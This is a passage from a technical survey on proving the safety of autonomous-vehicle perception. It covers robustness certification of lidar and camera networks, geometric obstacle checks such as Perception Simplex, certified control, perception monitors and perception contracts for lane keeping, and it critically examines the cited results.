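The certified changes are tiny. A length of 0.1 lets an attacker change one colour value by about 25 brightness levels, or 10,000 values by a quarter of a level each. The Cityscapes figures also cover all pixels together, so an attacker could direct the whole change at one pedestrian. Massena and colleagues can address this by restricting the calculation to the pixels of a single class, but they report the result only for finding polyps in images from inside the bowel, where an attack of length 0.1 could make the network miss at most 61%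 of the polyp pixels. A similar figure for pedestrians would be more useful to a carmaker than the 81.80% figure for all pixels.

### Rotated and shifted points

Lidar networks receive a list of points instead of a grid of pixels. PointNet, an early design that many later ones build on, computes a set of features for each point separately. Max pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature over all points, so the order of the points doesn't affect the result.

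Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, presented 3DCertify, the first verifier for such networks. Its main application is rotation. When an object turns by an angle θ around the vertical axis, a point at (x, y) moves to

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

Bound propagation requires linear bounds, so 3DCertify replaces each curve with its tangent at the midpoint of the range and adds a bound on the error. Over a range of 2 degrees, a point at distance 1 from the axis deviates from its tangent by at most about 0.00015. To keep the error this small, the verifier splits the rotation range from -60 to 60 degrees into 60 pieces of 2 degrees and proves each separately.

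The 3DCertify experiments used ModelNet40, a collection of single objects in 40 categories, such as tables and aeroplanes, rather than lidar scans of roads. Each object had 64 points. With the rotation range split into 2-degree pieces, 3DCertify proved that 95.7% of the objects PointNet classified correctly were robust to rotations of up to 60 degrees around the vertical axis. Plain intervals with the same split proved 54.3%. For simultaneous rotations of up to 5 degrees around all three axes, 3DCertify proved 58.7%. The number of pieces grows quickly with each extra axis, and three axes required 125.

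Robustness is harder to prove when points move independently, as it is when pixels change independently. Lorenz and colleagues let every coordinate change by 0.01, roughly 1% of the object's size, or a few centimetres for a car. After ordinary training, they couldn't prove a single object robust. Training the network for provable robustness raised the share of objects proved robust to 91.4%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. With 2,048 points, the same training made 94.9% of the correctly classified objects provably robust.

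They also verified a version of PointNet that labels the parts of an object, such as the legs of a chair. With 1,024 points and rotations of up to 5 degrees, 95.5% of the correctly labelled points provably kept their labels.

### Why pooling and sparse convolution get in the way

Max pooling is easy to bound if one input is always the largest. Otherwise the verifier needs a line above the maximum. Suppose x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25, and x₂ between 0 and 1. Earlier verifiers used the constant 1 as the upper bound, which discards any connection with the inputs and therefore with the rotation angle. Lorenz and colleagues use

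max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂

which is 0.25 when x₂ is 0 and reaches 1 only when x₂ does. Finding such bounds for thousands of inputs at once would take far too long, so 3DCertify pools the points in groups of at most ten and then pools the results.

The bounds still get looser as the number of points grows. The table shows the share of objects proved robust to rotations of up to 3 degrees without splitting the range.

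| Number of points | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant upper bound | 95.1% | 91.3% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Bound of Lorenz and colleagues | 97.5% | 93.5% | 66.7% | 37.1% |

A full nuScenes sweep has up to 70,000 points. 3DCertify can bound the rotated positions of up to 300,000 points from real scans, but those bounds are only the input to the proof, and the network still has to pool the points.

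*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) offers tighter pooling bounds. In a test with point shifts of up to 0.005, these bounds certified the same share of objects as 3DCertify for two of the PointNets, which suggests the shifts were too small for the difference to matter. Lorenz and colleagues also left out PointNet's alignment networks, which rotate the input into a standard position and improve accuracy. These networks multiply two quantities that both depend on the points, much like attention in a transformer. *3DVerifier* (Mu and Ruan, 2022) added linear bounds for this multiplication, which made it possible to verify the complete PointNet.

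Rain and dust can add or remove lidar points, which changes the number of inputs. For PointNet, the effect of removing one point is simple to bound, because each max-pooled feature can fall no further than the second-largest value among the points. An added point can raise many features at once, by amounts that depend on where it may appear. Lorenz and colleagues mention a sampling method that certifies classifiers against a few added or deleted points, with a probabilistic guarantee.

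Many lidar detectors for vehicles divide the space around the car into small cells instead of processing the points directly. They then use sparse convolution, which computes values only for occupied cells and their surroundings. A point that crosses a cell boundary can change which cells the network processes, so the output may change abruptly. If cells are 10 centimetres wide and points can move by 2 centimetres along each axis, about 64% of the points could cross a cell boundary horizontally. A deterministic verifier would have to cover every combination of crossings. No published deterministic proof appears to exist for this kind of detector.

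### Camera and lidar together

Sampling avoids this difficulty because it needs only the detector's output. Huang, Chu and colleagues (*COMMIT*, 2025) used median smoothing to certify three camera-lidar fusion detectors. They describe this as the first certification of fusion systems. For comparison, they also certified a camera detector, MonoCon, and a lidar detector, SECOND, which uses sparse convolution.

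The perturbation sets cover a car ahead that turns by up to 30 degrees either way, or whose distance varies between 10 and 15 metres, with both sensors registering the same movement. In each of 62 simulated scenes per movement, the smoothed detector had to report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 and, separately, place its three-dimensional box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

The amount of noise that suits a camera image may not suit a point cloud. Huang, Chu and colleagues therefore allow separate noise levels, σₓ for the image and σₚ for the points. They divide the movement into small steps, 0.1 degrees for rotation, and calculate how far the data can change between one step and the next. If the image changes by at most Mₓ and the points by at most Mₚ, the median confidence anywhere between the steps is no lower than the lowest q-th percentile found at the steps, where

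q = Φ( −√( Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ² ) )

For example, if Mₓ is 0.1, Mₚ is 0.075 and both noise levels are 0.25, the square root is 0.5 and q is 0.31. The program finds the 31st percentile of the noisy results at each step and takes the lowest. It uses similar percentiles to bound the box's position, size and angle, and from these it computes a lower bound on the IoU. With 600 steps and 1,000 noisy copies per step, one rotation scene takes 600,000 detector runs.

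The calculation assumes that, within a small step, the data change most at the end points. Huang, Chu and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment, but a proof would have to establish it for every angle in between. They also set both noise levels to 0.25 for rotation and both to 0.5 for distance, so the benefit of choosing them separately remains untested.

The table gives the percentage of scenes certified for confidence, then for IoU. The overall confidence in the sampling is 95%.

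| Detector | Sensors | Rotation up to 20° | Rotation up to 30° | Distance 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 / 69.4 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 | 85.5 / 0 |

The value of 99.7 for MVX-Net must be an error. No number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage, and a valid lower bound can't exceed 93.5%, the share of scenes the same smoothed detector got right under attack.

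Huang, Chu and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that fusion detectors are more robust than single-sensor ones. The fairest comparison is between CLOCs and SECOND, because CLOCs combines SECOND with a camera detector. Adding the camera raised the certified share for confidence in every test. For IoU, it raised the share for large rotations and changes in distance, but lowered it from 100% to 69.4% for rotations of up to 20 degrees. FocalsConv, another fusion detector, did worse than the camera alone when the distance varied over the full range.

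SECOND's results of zero for confidence depend heavily on the threshold of 0.8. Its bounding boxes were accurate in the same scenes, and Autoware's default threshold is 0.35. A carmaker that used a lower threshold could get a different ranking.

A guaranteed IoU of zero can reflect either a loose bound or a real failure to place the box correctly. When an attacker chose the worst rotation of up to 20 degrees, the smoothed MVX-Net still placed its box well enough in every scene, so its zero comes from a loose bound. FocalsConv placed its box badly in every scene under the same attack. It was guaranteed to report a car but not to report it in the right place, which a planner also needs.

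All of these scenes come from the CARLA simulator, with camera images of only 64 by 87 pixels. The five detectors found every car in the unaltered scenes. MonoCon's average precision on KITTI's real images is 19%, so the simulated task is much easier.

### Depth, lanes and the view from above

No proof appears to have been published for networks that estimate the depth of every pixel, detect lane markings, or merge several camera images into a bird's-eye-view map of the surroundings. The nearest results are for networks with much smaller outputs. In the cGAN benchmark, the verified output is a single distance to the vehicle ahead, and Cheng and colleagues' proof for Audi covers a waypoint, not the lane markings.

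A depth property would be easy to write, since it could simply require every pixel's estimate to stay within, say, 5% of its original value. The method of Hashemi and colleagues computes a range for every output, so it should apply to depth networks with little change, although the guarantee would again cover only random perturbations. Lane detectors often output curves, and a proof would need a rule for how far a curve may shift before the car leaves its lane. Bird's-eye-view networks are probably the hardest to verify because they take several large images at once and many use attention, which is difficult to bound even in the competition's tiny transformers.

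## Tracking, geometric obstacle detection and run-time checks

Trackers and many lidar programs are ordinary algorithms, not neural networks, so engineers can analyse them line by line. When nobody can verify a learned detector, engineers can run a simpler program of this kind alongside it, prove something about the simpler program, and let that program stop the car.

### Filters and trackers

A tracker usually estimates each object's position with a Kalman filter, which averages a prediction with a new measurement and gives more weight to the one with the smaller variance. For a single distance, let p be the prediction, with variance P, and m the measurement, with variance R:

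K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = p + K(m − p)

new variance = (1 − K)P

If the filter predicts a car at 40 metres with a variance of 4, and the lidar measures 43 metres with a variance of 1, the Kalman gain K is 0.8, the new estimate is 42.4 metres and the new variance is 0.8.

Engineers might prove that the code computes these formulas correctly, or that rounding errors never produce an impossible result such as a negative variance. Neither proof limits how far the estimate can be from the car's true position, because that depends on the sensor. Suppose K is fixed, a measurement is never wrong by more than V, and the car's movement between measurements never differs from the prediction by more than W. Once the error is below

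V + (1 − K)W / K

it stays below. With K at 0.8, V at 1 metre and W at 0.5 metres, the limit is 1.125 metres.

The standard theory of tracking filters assumes that errors are random, independent, zero on average and of known variance. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that these assumptions rarely hold in practice. Suppose a lidar always measures half a metre too far, and the filter assumes a variance of 1 square metre for each measurement. After 100 measurements of a parked car, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, but its estimate is still wrong by half a metre, even if the code is flawless. The paper proposes correcting the filter with conformal prediction, which sets the error limit from recorded data.

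*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that engineers have to combine mathematical arguments with tests to certify a Kalman filter. A correct implementation isn't enough, because the filter's behaviour also depends on measured data and on assumptions about noise.

The strictest proofs use a proof assistant, a program whose small trusted core checks every step. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists such proofs for a controller that swings a pendulum upright and for several stability results, but reports that control engineers haven't widely adopted these tools. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) is closer to perception, but it concerns tilt, not the position of another road user. In *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, Doll and Shames (2026) introduce a library for the Lean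 proof assistant and warn that Lean checks theorems but not definitions. A machine-checked filter could therefore still rest on the wrong noise model. Machine-checked proofs of the filters in vehicle trackers are hard to find, as are proofs of complete multi-object trackers.

A tracker also has to match new detections with existing tracks. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018) describes this as an assignment problem, in which each measurement goes to exactly one track. The program looks for the assignment that minimises an objective, such as the total distance between predicted and measured positions. Engineers can prove that it finds the minimum, but that assignment may still be wrong. Suppose the tracker predicts pedestrian A at 10.0 metres and B at 10.6, but they pass each other sooner than expected, so A is at 10.5 and B at 10.1. The total distance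 is 1.0 metres for the correct match and 0.2 for the swapped one, so a program that correctly minimises distance swaps their identities.

The tracker matches detections to tracks correctly if every detection lies within a distance e of its own track's prediction and the predictions are more than 2e apart. Each detection is then closest to its own track's prediction, so the assignment with the smallest total distance is correct. In a crowd, the predictions are too close together to meet this condition. The condition also assumes that the detector reports every object exactly once, which nobody can prove for a learned detector.

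### A geometric detector beside the learned one

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the lidar analysis in the group's conference paper *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) to a complete safety system that does not rely on the learned detector to find every obstacle. The main driving software is Baidu's open-source Apollo. A geometric lidar program, Depth Clustering, runs beside it. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that is missing from Apollo's list, and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety system brakes.

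Depth Clustering first separates obstacles from the road. A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. In every direction, the program starts with the lowest beam and computes the slope between each point and the one above it. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks the upper point as part of an obstacle.

If two beams hit a vertical obstacle, the slope between their points is 90 degrees. The slope has therefore risen from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step was 45 degrees or more. This is well above the threshold, which proves that the obstacle is detected. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on the slope from the last point on the road.

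Suppose the lidar is 2.184 metres above the road, as on the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo, and three neighbouring beams point 4.3, 4.0 and 3.7 degrees downwards. At distance D, a beam pointing down by an angle ξ is at height

H = 2.184 − D · tan ξ

For a box 30 metres away, the lowest beam hits the road a metre in front of it. The other two beams are 9 and 24 centimetres above the road when they reach the box. Both hit a box 25 centimetres tall, so the program is certain to mark it as an obstacle. Only the lower of the two hits a box 10 centimetres tall, and the slope from the point on the road to the point on the box is only 5 degrees, so the program treats the box as road.

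The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- Every beam that meets something solid within range returns a measurable signal.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which for Waymo's lidar means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle, which for Waymo's main lidar excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres.

Further results cover sloping obstacles, gaps beneath an obstacle, changes in the slope of the road, and range errors with a known limit. For the Waymo lidar, the smallest obstacle height that guarantees detection was below half a metre in every plotted case, at distances up to 75 metres.

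By the paper's rule of thumb, haze shortens the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. Waymo's 75 metres would become 7.5 metres in haze and 0.75 metres in dense fog. In dense fog, the range would end before the lowest beam reached the road, so the guarantee would cover nothing.

The proof also covers only the step that removes the road. Depth Clustering then groups points into objects and filters out noise, and an error in either step could lose an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this, but their collision guarantee assumes the final list contains the obstacle.

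### How fast the car may drive

If the program can guarantee detection at a certain distance, the car has to be able to stop within it. Let D be that distance minus a safety margin, a the braking deceleration and L the delay before braking. Then the highest safe speed v satisfies

D = vL + v² / 2a

For the simulated car, Bansal and colleagues used a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, the height they used for the back of a saloon car. These values give a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. This limit implies that D is only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. A lidar with more than the simulated one's 32 lasers would allow a higher speed.

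The delay of 0.01 seconds is too optimistic. In the group's measurements, the safety programs took up to 0.048 seconds in total, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s. The guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Bansal and colleagues checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The scenes contain 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the main lidar and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 of these and flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. In the other 10, which all involved the same vehicle, the detector had split one obstacle into two boxes. They concluded that the detector had missed nothing.

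Zero misses in 7,565 independent cases would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.04%. The evidence here is weaker because the same car appears in many consecutive frames, so the cases aren't independent. The comparison also leaves out 5,194 obstacles that were too close for the main lidar. Waymo's cars have extra sensors for that area, but the experiment didn't use them.

In the simulator, a car approached a stationary vehicle at starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and from distances of 10 to 100 metres. Three configurations with 10 repetitions gave 2,400 runs. In one configuration, Apollo's list omitted the vehicle. In another, the car braked from the first moment, which is the best possible response. These two configurations had identical outcomes at 5, 10 and 15 m/s, but at 20 m/s and above, the car with the faulty list crashed more often. The runs therefore support the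 claim up to 15 m/s but include no speeds between 15 m/s and the limit of 17.71 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues give no rate of false alarms. In the one speed trace they show, the car starts at 1 m/s with the obstacle in the next lane, and the safety system causes some extra braking, which they describe as minimal. False alarms helped in some of the faster runs, because the unnecessary braking left more time to avoid the real obstacle. On a busy road, emergency braking for a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision, so a carmaker would need to know the false alarm rate before using the system.

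### Making the main software supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues argued a year earlier that a safety monitor with its own simple perception can't simultaneously be easy to verify, reliable at preventing collisions and free of needless braking. In their example, a monitor that brakes when 10% of the lidar points are close may miss a motorcycle that covers fewer points, but brake for heavy snowfall. Filtering out the snow requires a more complicated program, which is harder to verify. The Waymo test doesn't settle this, because all 16 scenes had clear weather.

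In their alternative, certified control, the main software must supply evidence that driving on is safe, and a small program checks that evidence. The evidence, called a certificate, includes a selection of lidar points arranged in rows. The lidar is meant to sign each point cryptographically so that the main software can omit points but can't invent them. The prototype lacks these signatures, but in a separate test, signing and checking 100 points took only 1.4 milliseconds.

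Suppose the car needs 20 metres to stop and the lane is 3 metres wide. The checker requires every point to be at least 20 metres away. It then projects the points along their lines of sight onto an imaginary wall 20 metres ahead. A point 40 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right lands half a metre to the right on this wall. Each row of projected points must reach both edges of the lane, and neighbouring points in a row may be at most, say, 30 centimetres apart. A similar limit applies to the gap between rows.

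If a snowflake reflects a beam 6 metres ahead, the main software leaves that point out of the certificate. The points on either side might be 25 centimetres apart, so the checker accepts the certificate. If the software mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out its points, the gap might be 80 centimetres, which is too wide, so the checker rejects the certificate. If the software keeps the branch's points, the checker also rejects the certificate because they are too close to the vehicle.

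The safety argument relies on the fact that if neighbouring points on a line are at most 30 centimetres apart, any segment longer than 30 centimetres contains at least one of them. A large enough obstacle would therefore have blocked one of the beams in the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved this fact by hand and had Z3, an automatic theorem prover, check it for up to 99 points. They also proved by hand that the checker's code follows its specification. The checker has 32 lines, compared with 2,162 for the software that filters the snow and builds the certificate.

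However, the paper's stated limit on an obstacle's height is slightly too low. Suppose rows may be 20 centimetres apart and points may lie 5 centimetres above or below their row. The paper would then rule out wide obstacles taller than 25 centimetres. But if the lower row's points all lie 5 centimetres too low and the upper row's all lie 5 centimetres too high, the gap is 30 centimetres. Z3 couldn't expose this error because it checked only a single line of points.

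The certificate also covers less of the road close to the car. The lines of sight from the lidar to the wall form a pyramid that narrows towards the lidar and is only 75 centimetres wide at a distance of 5 metres. On a straight road, the checker would have rejected a stationary obstacle when it was still 20 metres away, but a child who steps out 5 metres ahead may be in the car's path and outside the pyramid.

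Jackson and colleagues tested the lidar checker on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to simulate snow and plastic cables to simulate branches. The checker accepted certificates when confetti was falling but the path was clear, and it rejected certificates that omitted the cables. The researchers did not measure how often it rejected safe situations.

An empty road could be one such situation. If the lidar is 2 metres above the road, a beam that crosses the wall at a height of 1.5 metres doesn't reach the road until 80 metres. A lidar with a range of 75 metres would get no return from it, so the certificate would have a gap unless something farther along the road reflected the beam. Accepting missing returns as proof of free space would be dangerous, because an obstacle that absorbs the beam also returns nothing. Perception Simplex has the opposite weakness. The car drives on if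 an obstacle returns no points, because Depth Clustering can't report it.

A second checker, which Jackson and colleagues haven't formally verified, examines lane lines. The main software supplies the camera image and two curves. The checker tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they match bright lines or edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several incorrect lane lines. It also rejected certificates when a line had faded or when cars waiting at a traffic light hid the markings. The group again gives no rate. A checker that stops the car at every queue would be unusable, so they suggest combining evidence from several frames to handle cases where the markings are hard to see.

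### What an obstacle check leaves out

These lidar checks establish only whether something is in the vehicle's path, not what it is, what it will do next or whether a traffic light is red.

Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid collisions without knowing an obstacle's class. Their formula for a successful journey depends only on the total area that obstacles occupy at each moment, not on which parts are cars or pedestrians. This is true if the program knows the area in advance. For moving road users it has to predict the area, and the class helps with that by distinguishing a lamp post from a child who may move. The safety system instead considers every place an obstacle could reach at its maximum acceleration. This accounts for anything a road user might intend to do, but it can make the car brake for people who were never going to enter the road.

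An object's class also matters for deciding whether to brake. Jackson and colleagues note that their lidar checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Emergency braking for a bag on a motorway may be more dangerous than driving over it.

Bansal and colleagues' strongest evidence for starting with obstacles is four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored the pedestrian as a result. A working obstacle check might have helped in all four, although the guarantee does not cover the fourth because the pedestrian was moving.

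The objection is therefore right about the scope of these checks. A red light leaves the road physically clear, so no lidar check of this kind will stop the car for it, and carmakers would still need other evidence for the traffic-light classifier. But a guaranteed stop for stationary obstacles would be valuable, so the objection isn't a reason to reject the checks.

### Identifying the faulty module

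Comparing the outputs of perception modules can reveal errors in classification as well as in obstacle detection. If the camera detector reports a cyclist and the lidar detector reports a car in the same place, at least one is wrong. In 2020, Antonante and colleagues used a theory developed for multiprocessor computers to study how many faulty modules a monitor can identify from such comparisons.

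Suppose five processors form a ring and each tests the next. A working processor always reports correctly, but a faulty one may report anything. If processor 5 reports that 1 is faulty, 1 reports that 2 is faulty, and all other tests pass, then either 1 alone is faulty and its report on 2 is wrong, or both 1 and 2 are faulty. The monitor can identify the faulty processor only under the assumption that there is at most one.

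To identify up to t faulty modules, the system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, and at least t others must test each one. The tests must also connect the modules closely enough. In an example with 11 modules that estimate a vehicle's own position, the monitor could identify only one fault.

Checks across time seem to make more faults identifiable. Three of those modules run 100 times a second. Combining three consecutive moments and adding tests between them raised the number of identifiable faults from one to three. However, the theory counts a module separately at each moment, so a module that stays faulty across all three counts as three faults, which is the limit.

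These theorems establish that the monitor will correctly identify the faulty modules if its tests behave as assumed and there aren't too many faults, but they don't guarantee that any detector will find a pedestrian.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied the method to obstacle detection in Apollo. Their monitor compares the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and fusion modules in pairs. For each pair it tests whether the number of objects, their positions and their classes agree, which makes 18 tests. The number of faults it is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable these tests are:

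| Assumption about the tests | Identifiable faults |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever any fault it covers is present | 5 |
| A test may pass if all the faults it covers are present | 3 |
| A test may pass whenever any fault is present | 0 |

The first assumption is unrealistic because two detectors that miss the same pedestrian agree with each other. The deterministic monitor in the experiments used the weakest assumption, so it had no guarantee.

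The group also built monitors that learn from data how reliable each test is. In simulated scenes, the best monitor had 93.3% accuracy in classifying each possible fault as present or absent, compared with 92.4% for a simple rule that attributes every disagreement to the less trusted sensor. The simple rule did better on the easier task of detecting whether anything was wrong, with 89.1% accuracy against 76.7%.

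A statistical theorem limits how many mistakes such a monitor makes on average. With N possible faults and n test samples, the true average exceeds the observed one by at most

N · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with confidence 1 − δ. Here N is 16 and the test set has 165 samples. The best monitor made about 1.1 mistakes per sample, so at 95% confidence its true average is below 2.8. This assumes independent samples from the conditions in which the car will drive. The group took samples every 0.3 seconds from a small set of simulated scenes, so consecutive samples were probably similar.

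In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. For a few metres, neither the camera nor the lidar detector reported the deer, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped.

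## What a proof about one module is worth for the whole vehicle

Missing a deer in a field beside the road does no harm, but missing one in the car's lane can cause a crash. A proof about the detector alone treats both mistakes alike because it doesn't model the road or the brakes. Some researchers accept this limitation and verify one module at a time. Others replace perception with a simple description of its errors and verify the whole loop of sensing, control and motion.

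The best argument for starting with modules is that proofs about whole loops are difficult even without a camera. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems controlled by neural networks. All 12 benchmarks give the network exact values such as positions and speeds instead of sensor data. In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons receives five numbers, including the distance to the car ahead. The tool CORA takes about three seconds to prove that this distance stays safe for five seconds of driving when the car ahead suddenly slows down. Other benchmarks are harder, such as one in which a spacecraft docks with another. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's bounds on the spacecraft's position grew so wide that the proof failed. A camera would add millions of inputs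 to every step of such a proof.

Researchers who start with the loop argue that a module's error matters only if it leads to harm. Requiring a detector to be right about every object is more than the vehicle needs and more than anyone can prove. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) calls certifying predictions without the controller "inherently limited". The alternative is to write

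estimate = true value + error

and to prove safety for every error up to some limit. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a car's sideways position in its lane. The safety proof needs a limit on the error in that one number, but no model of the network that estimates it.

Researchers on each side tend to leave the connection between perception and vehicle safety to someone else. Jackson and colleagues observed that research on safe planning and control generally assumes that perception is reliable. Safety cases are the structured arguments that engineers write to justify a system's safety. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that safety cases for learned components did not connect the component's performance to the vehicle's safety requirements. The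 loop approach is the better guide to what needs proving, but it helps only if someone can establish the limit on the error.

### A contract for lane keeping

A perception contract states which estimates a module may return for each true state of the vehicle. Mitra and colleagues divide the safety argument into correctness, which means that the vehicle stays safe as long as the estimates obey the contract, and conformance, which means that the real module obeys it.

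Suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide and a car is 1.8 metres wide. The car stays in the lane as long as its centre is within 0.85 metres of the lane's centre. Let s be the car's true offset from the centre and ŝ the lane detector's estimate. At each step the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, while wind or a bend in the road pushes the car sideways by w, which is at most 0.2 metres in either direction:

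next s = s − 0.5ŝ + w

The contract limits the estimation error:

|ŝ − s| ≤ r

If the car is in the lane, its next offset is at most 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5r + 0.2, which is no more than 0.85 as long as r is at most 0.45. A car that starts in the lane therefore stays there if the estimate is never wrong by more than 45 centimetres. This short proof does not involve images, and it applies to any lane detector that meets the contract.

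A single limit is stricter than it needs to be. From the same formula, the car stays in the lane whenever

2s − 1.3 ≤ ŝ ≤ 2s + 1.3

In the middle of the lane, an error of 1.3 metres either way is harmless. At the edge, where s is 0.85, the detector may underestimate the offset by at most 0.45 metres but overestimate it by up to 2.15 metres, because an overestimate steers the car back towards the middle. Mitra and colleagues consider a fixed error limit too restrictive when lighting and weather vary, and describe state-dependent contracts written as logical formulas, decision trees or small networks. Some programs construct the contract automatically by searching only those that guarantee safety and selecting the one that agrees best with recorded data.

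Engineers can also change the controller. If it corrects 80% of the estimated offset instead of 50%, the permitted error rises from 0.45 to 0.60 metres. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) automates this by training a controller to tolerate errors that may be heavily biased and vary with the state. Its tests used two simple systems with artificial errors and one system in the CARLA simulator with a learned perception module.

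That leaves conformance, which engineers check on data. Suppose they collect 3,000 independent images with known offsets, and the detector meets the contract on all of them. They can then say with 95% confidence that it violates the contract on fewer than 0.1% of images from the same distribution. At 12 images a second, a rate of 0.1% would mean a violation every 83 seconds on average, and the lane-keeping proof holds only if there are none. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification* criticises earlier work for choosing the error limit by hand, which rules out a formal guarantee. It instead uses conformal prediction to derive a state-dependent limit from data, which makes its guarantee probabilistic.

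When the module fails the check, engineers can narrow the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. They start with a wide range, look for a contract that satisfies both parts, and shrink the range until they find one. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers have used this procedure to find safe ranges of lighting and sun angle for automated landing. Others have applied contracts to lane keeping in simulated vehicles and agricultural robots.

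### Why a network verifier can't prove the contract

A network verifier can't replace the check on data with a proof because, as Mitra and colleagues stress, the contract refers to the car's true offset s, which is neither an input nor an output of the network. A proof would have to show that

for every offset s and every image x in I(s): |F(x) − s| ≤ r

where I(s) is the set of all images that the camera could record at that offset. The network contains no information about I(s), so someone has to supply it.

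One option is a geometric model of the camera. In the pinhole model, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole, so the camera's position determines the image. NNLander-VeriF, a tool for aircraft landing, rewrites this model as a neural network and joins it to the perception and control network, so an ordinary verifier can analyse them together. The camera model includes the runway, so each new runway requires new modelling and training.

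Another method that Mitra and colleagues describe models the surroundings as triangles, as computer games do, and models the camera separately. It divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions from which the camera records exactly the same image, then follows each region through the loop. The largest test scenes had 800 triangle edges and took about an hour. A later version with a coarser description of the images scales much better, but a street with trees, parked cars and pedestrians would still need far more triangles. The test scenes also contain no rain, glare or dirt on the lens.

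Generative networks can produce more realistic images. Researchers trained one to turn an aircraft's position on a taxiway into a plausible camera image and connected it to the controller, which let existing tools prove properties of the whole control loop. As with generated perturbation sets, the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The researchers report recall, a measure of how well these images cover the plausible ones, but recall is estimated from data rather than proved.

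A third option starts from a model of perfect sensing and adds noise learned from real recordings. A generative model can easily imitate some noise, such as blur. For lidar beams that reflect off a surface and never return, researchers instead trained a classifier to predict which readings to disturb. They used the resulting sensor model to verify a small racing car, but the proof is meaningful only if the learned noise resembles real noise.

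Each of these models also has to run at every step of the proof, and looseness in the bounds accumulates. If each step makes the bounds 10% wider than necessary and the next step starts from the wider bounds, they are more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps. One remedy is to join several steps into one large network and bound them jointly. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the starting states into small cells. For each cell, it first simulates many runs to look for a failure. It then bounds the images the generator can produce, the actions the controller can take in response, and the states that can follow, and refines the analysis where necessary.

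### Counting errors with a confusion matrix

Instead of limiting perception errors, engineers can count them and calculate how often they lead to a crash. A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often a network gives each answer for each true state. Suppose a detector finds a stationary car in 700 of 1,000 images taken from 40 metres away, and in 900 of 1,000 taken from 30 metres. The vehicle can still stop if it detects the car at either distance. The chance of a crash is then

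0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3%

Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, do this calculation for systems with many states and steps. A larger network doesn't make the calculation harder, because only the network's error rates enter the model. Mitra and colleagues describe distance-dependent matrices like this one for object detectors.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that a miss at 40 metres doesn't make a miss at 30 metres more likely. If the detector fails on dark cars at dusk, it may miss the same cars both times, and the chance of a crash could be as high as 10%. Mitra and colleagues note that many methods model perception one moment at a time, and suggest that future work account for how observations develop over time.

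The error rates are also uncertain. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) account for some of this uncertainty in a study of automatic emergency braking. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and give each bin a range of detection rates instead of a single rate. For example, with 20 bins, 95% confidence overall requires 99.75% confidence in each bin. If the detector found the obstacle in 800 of 1,000 images in one bin, the range for that bin is about 76% to 84%.

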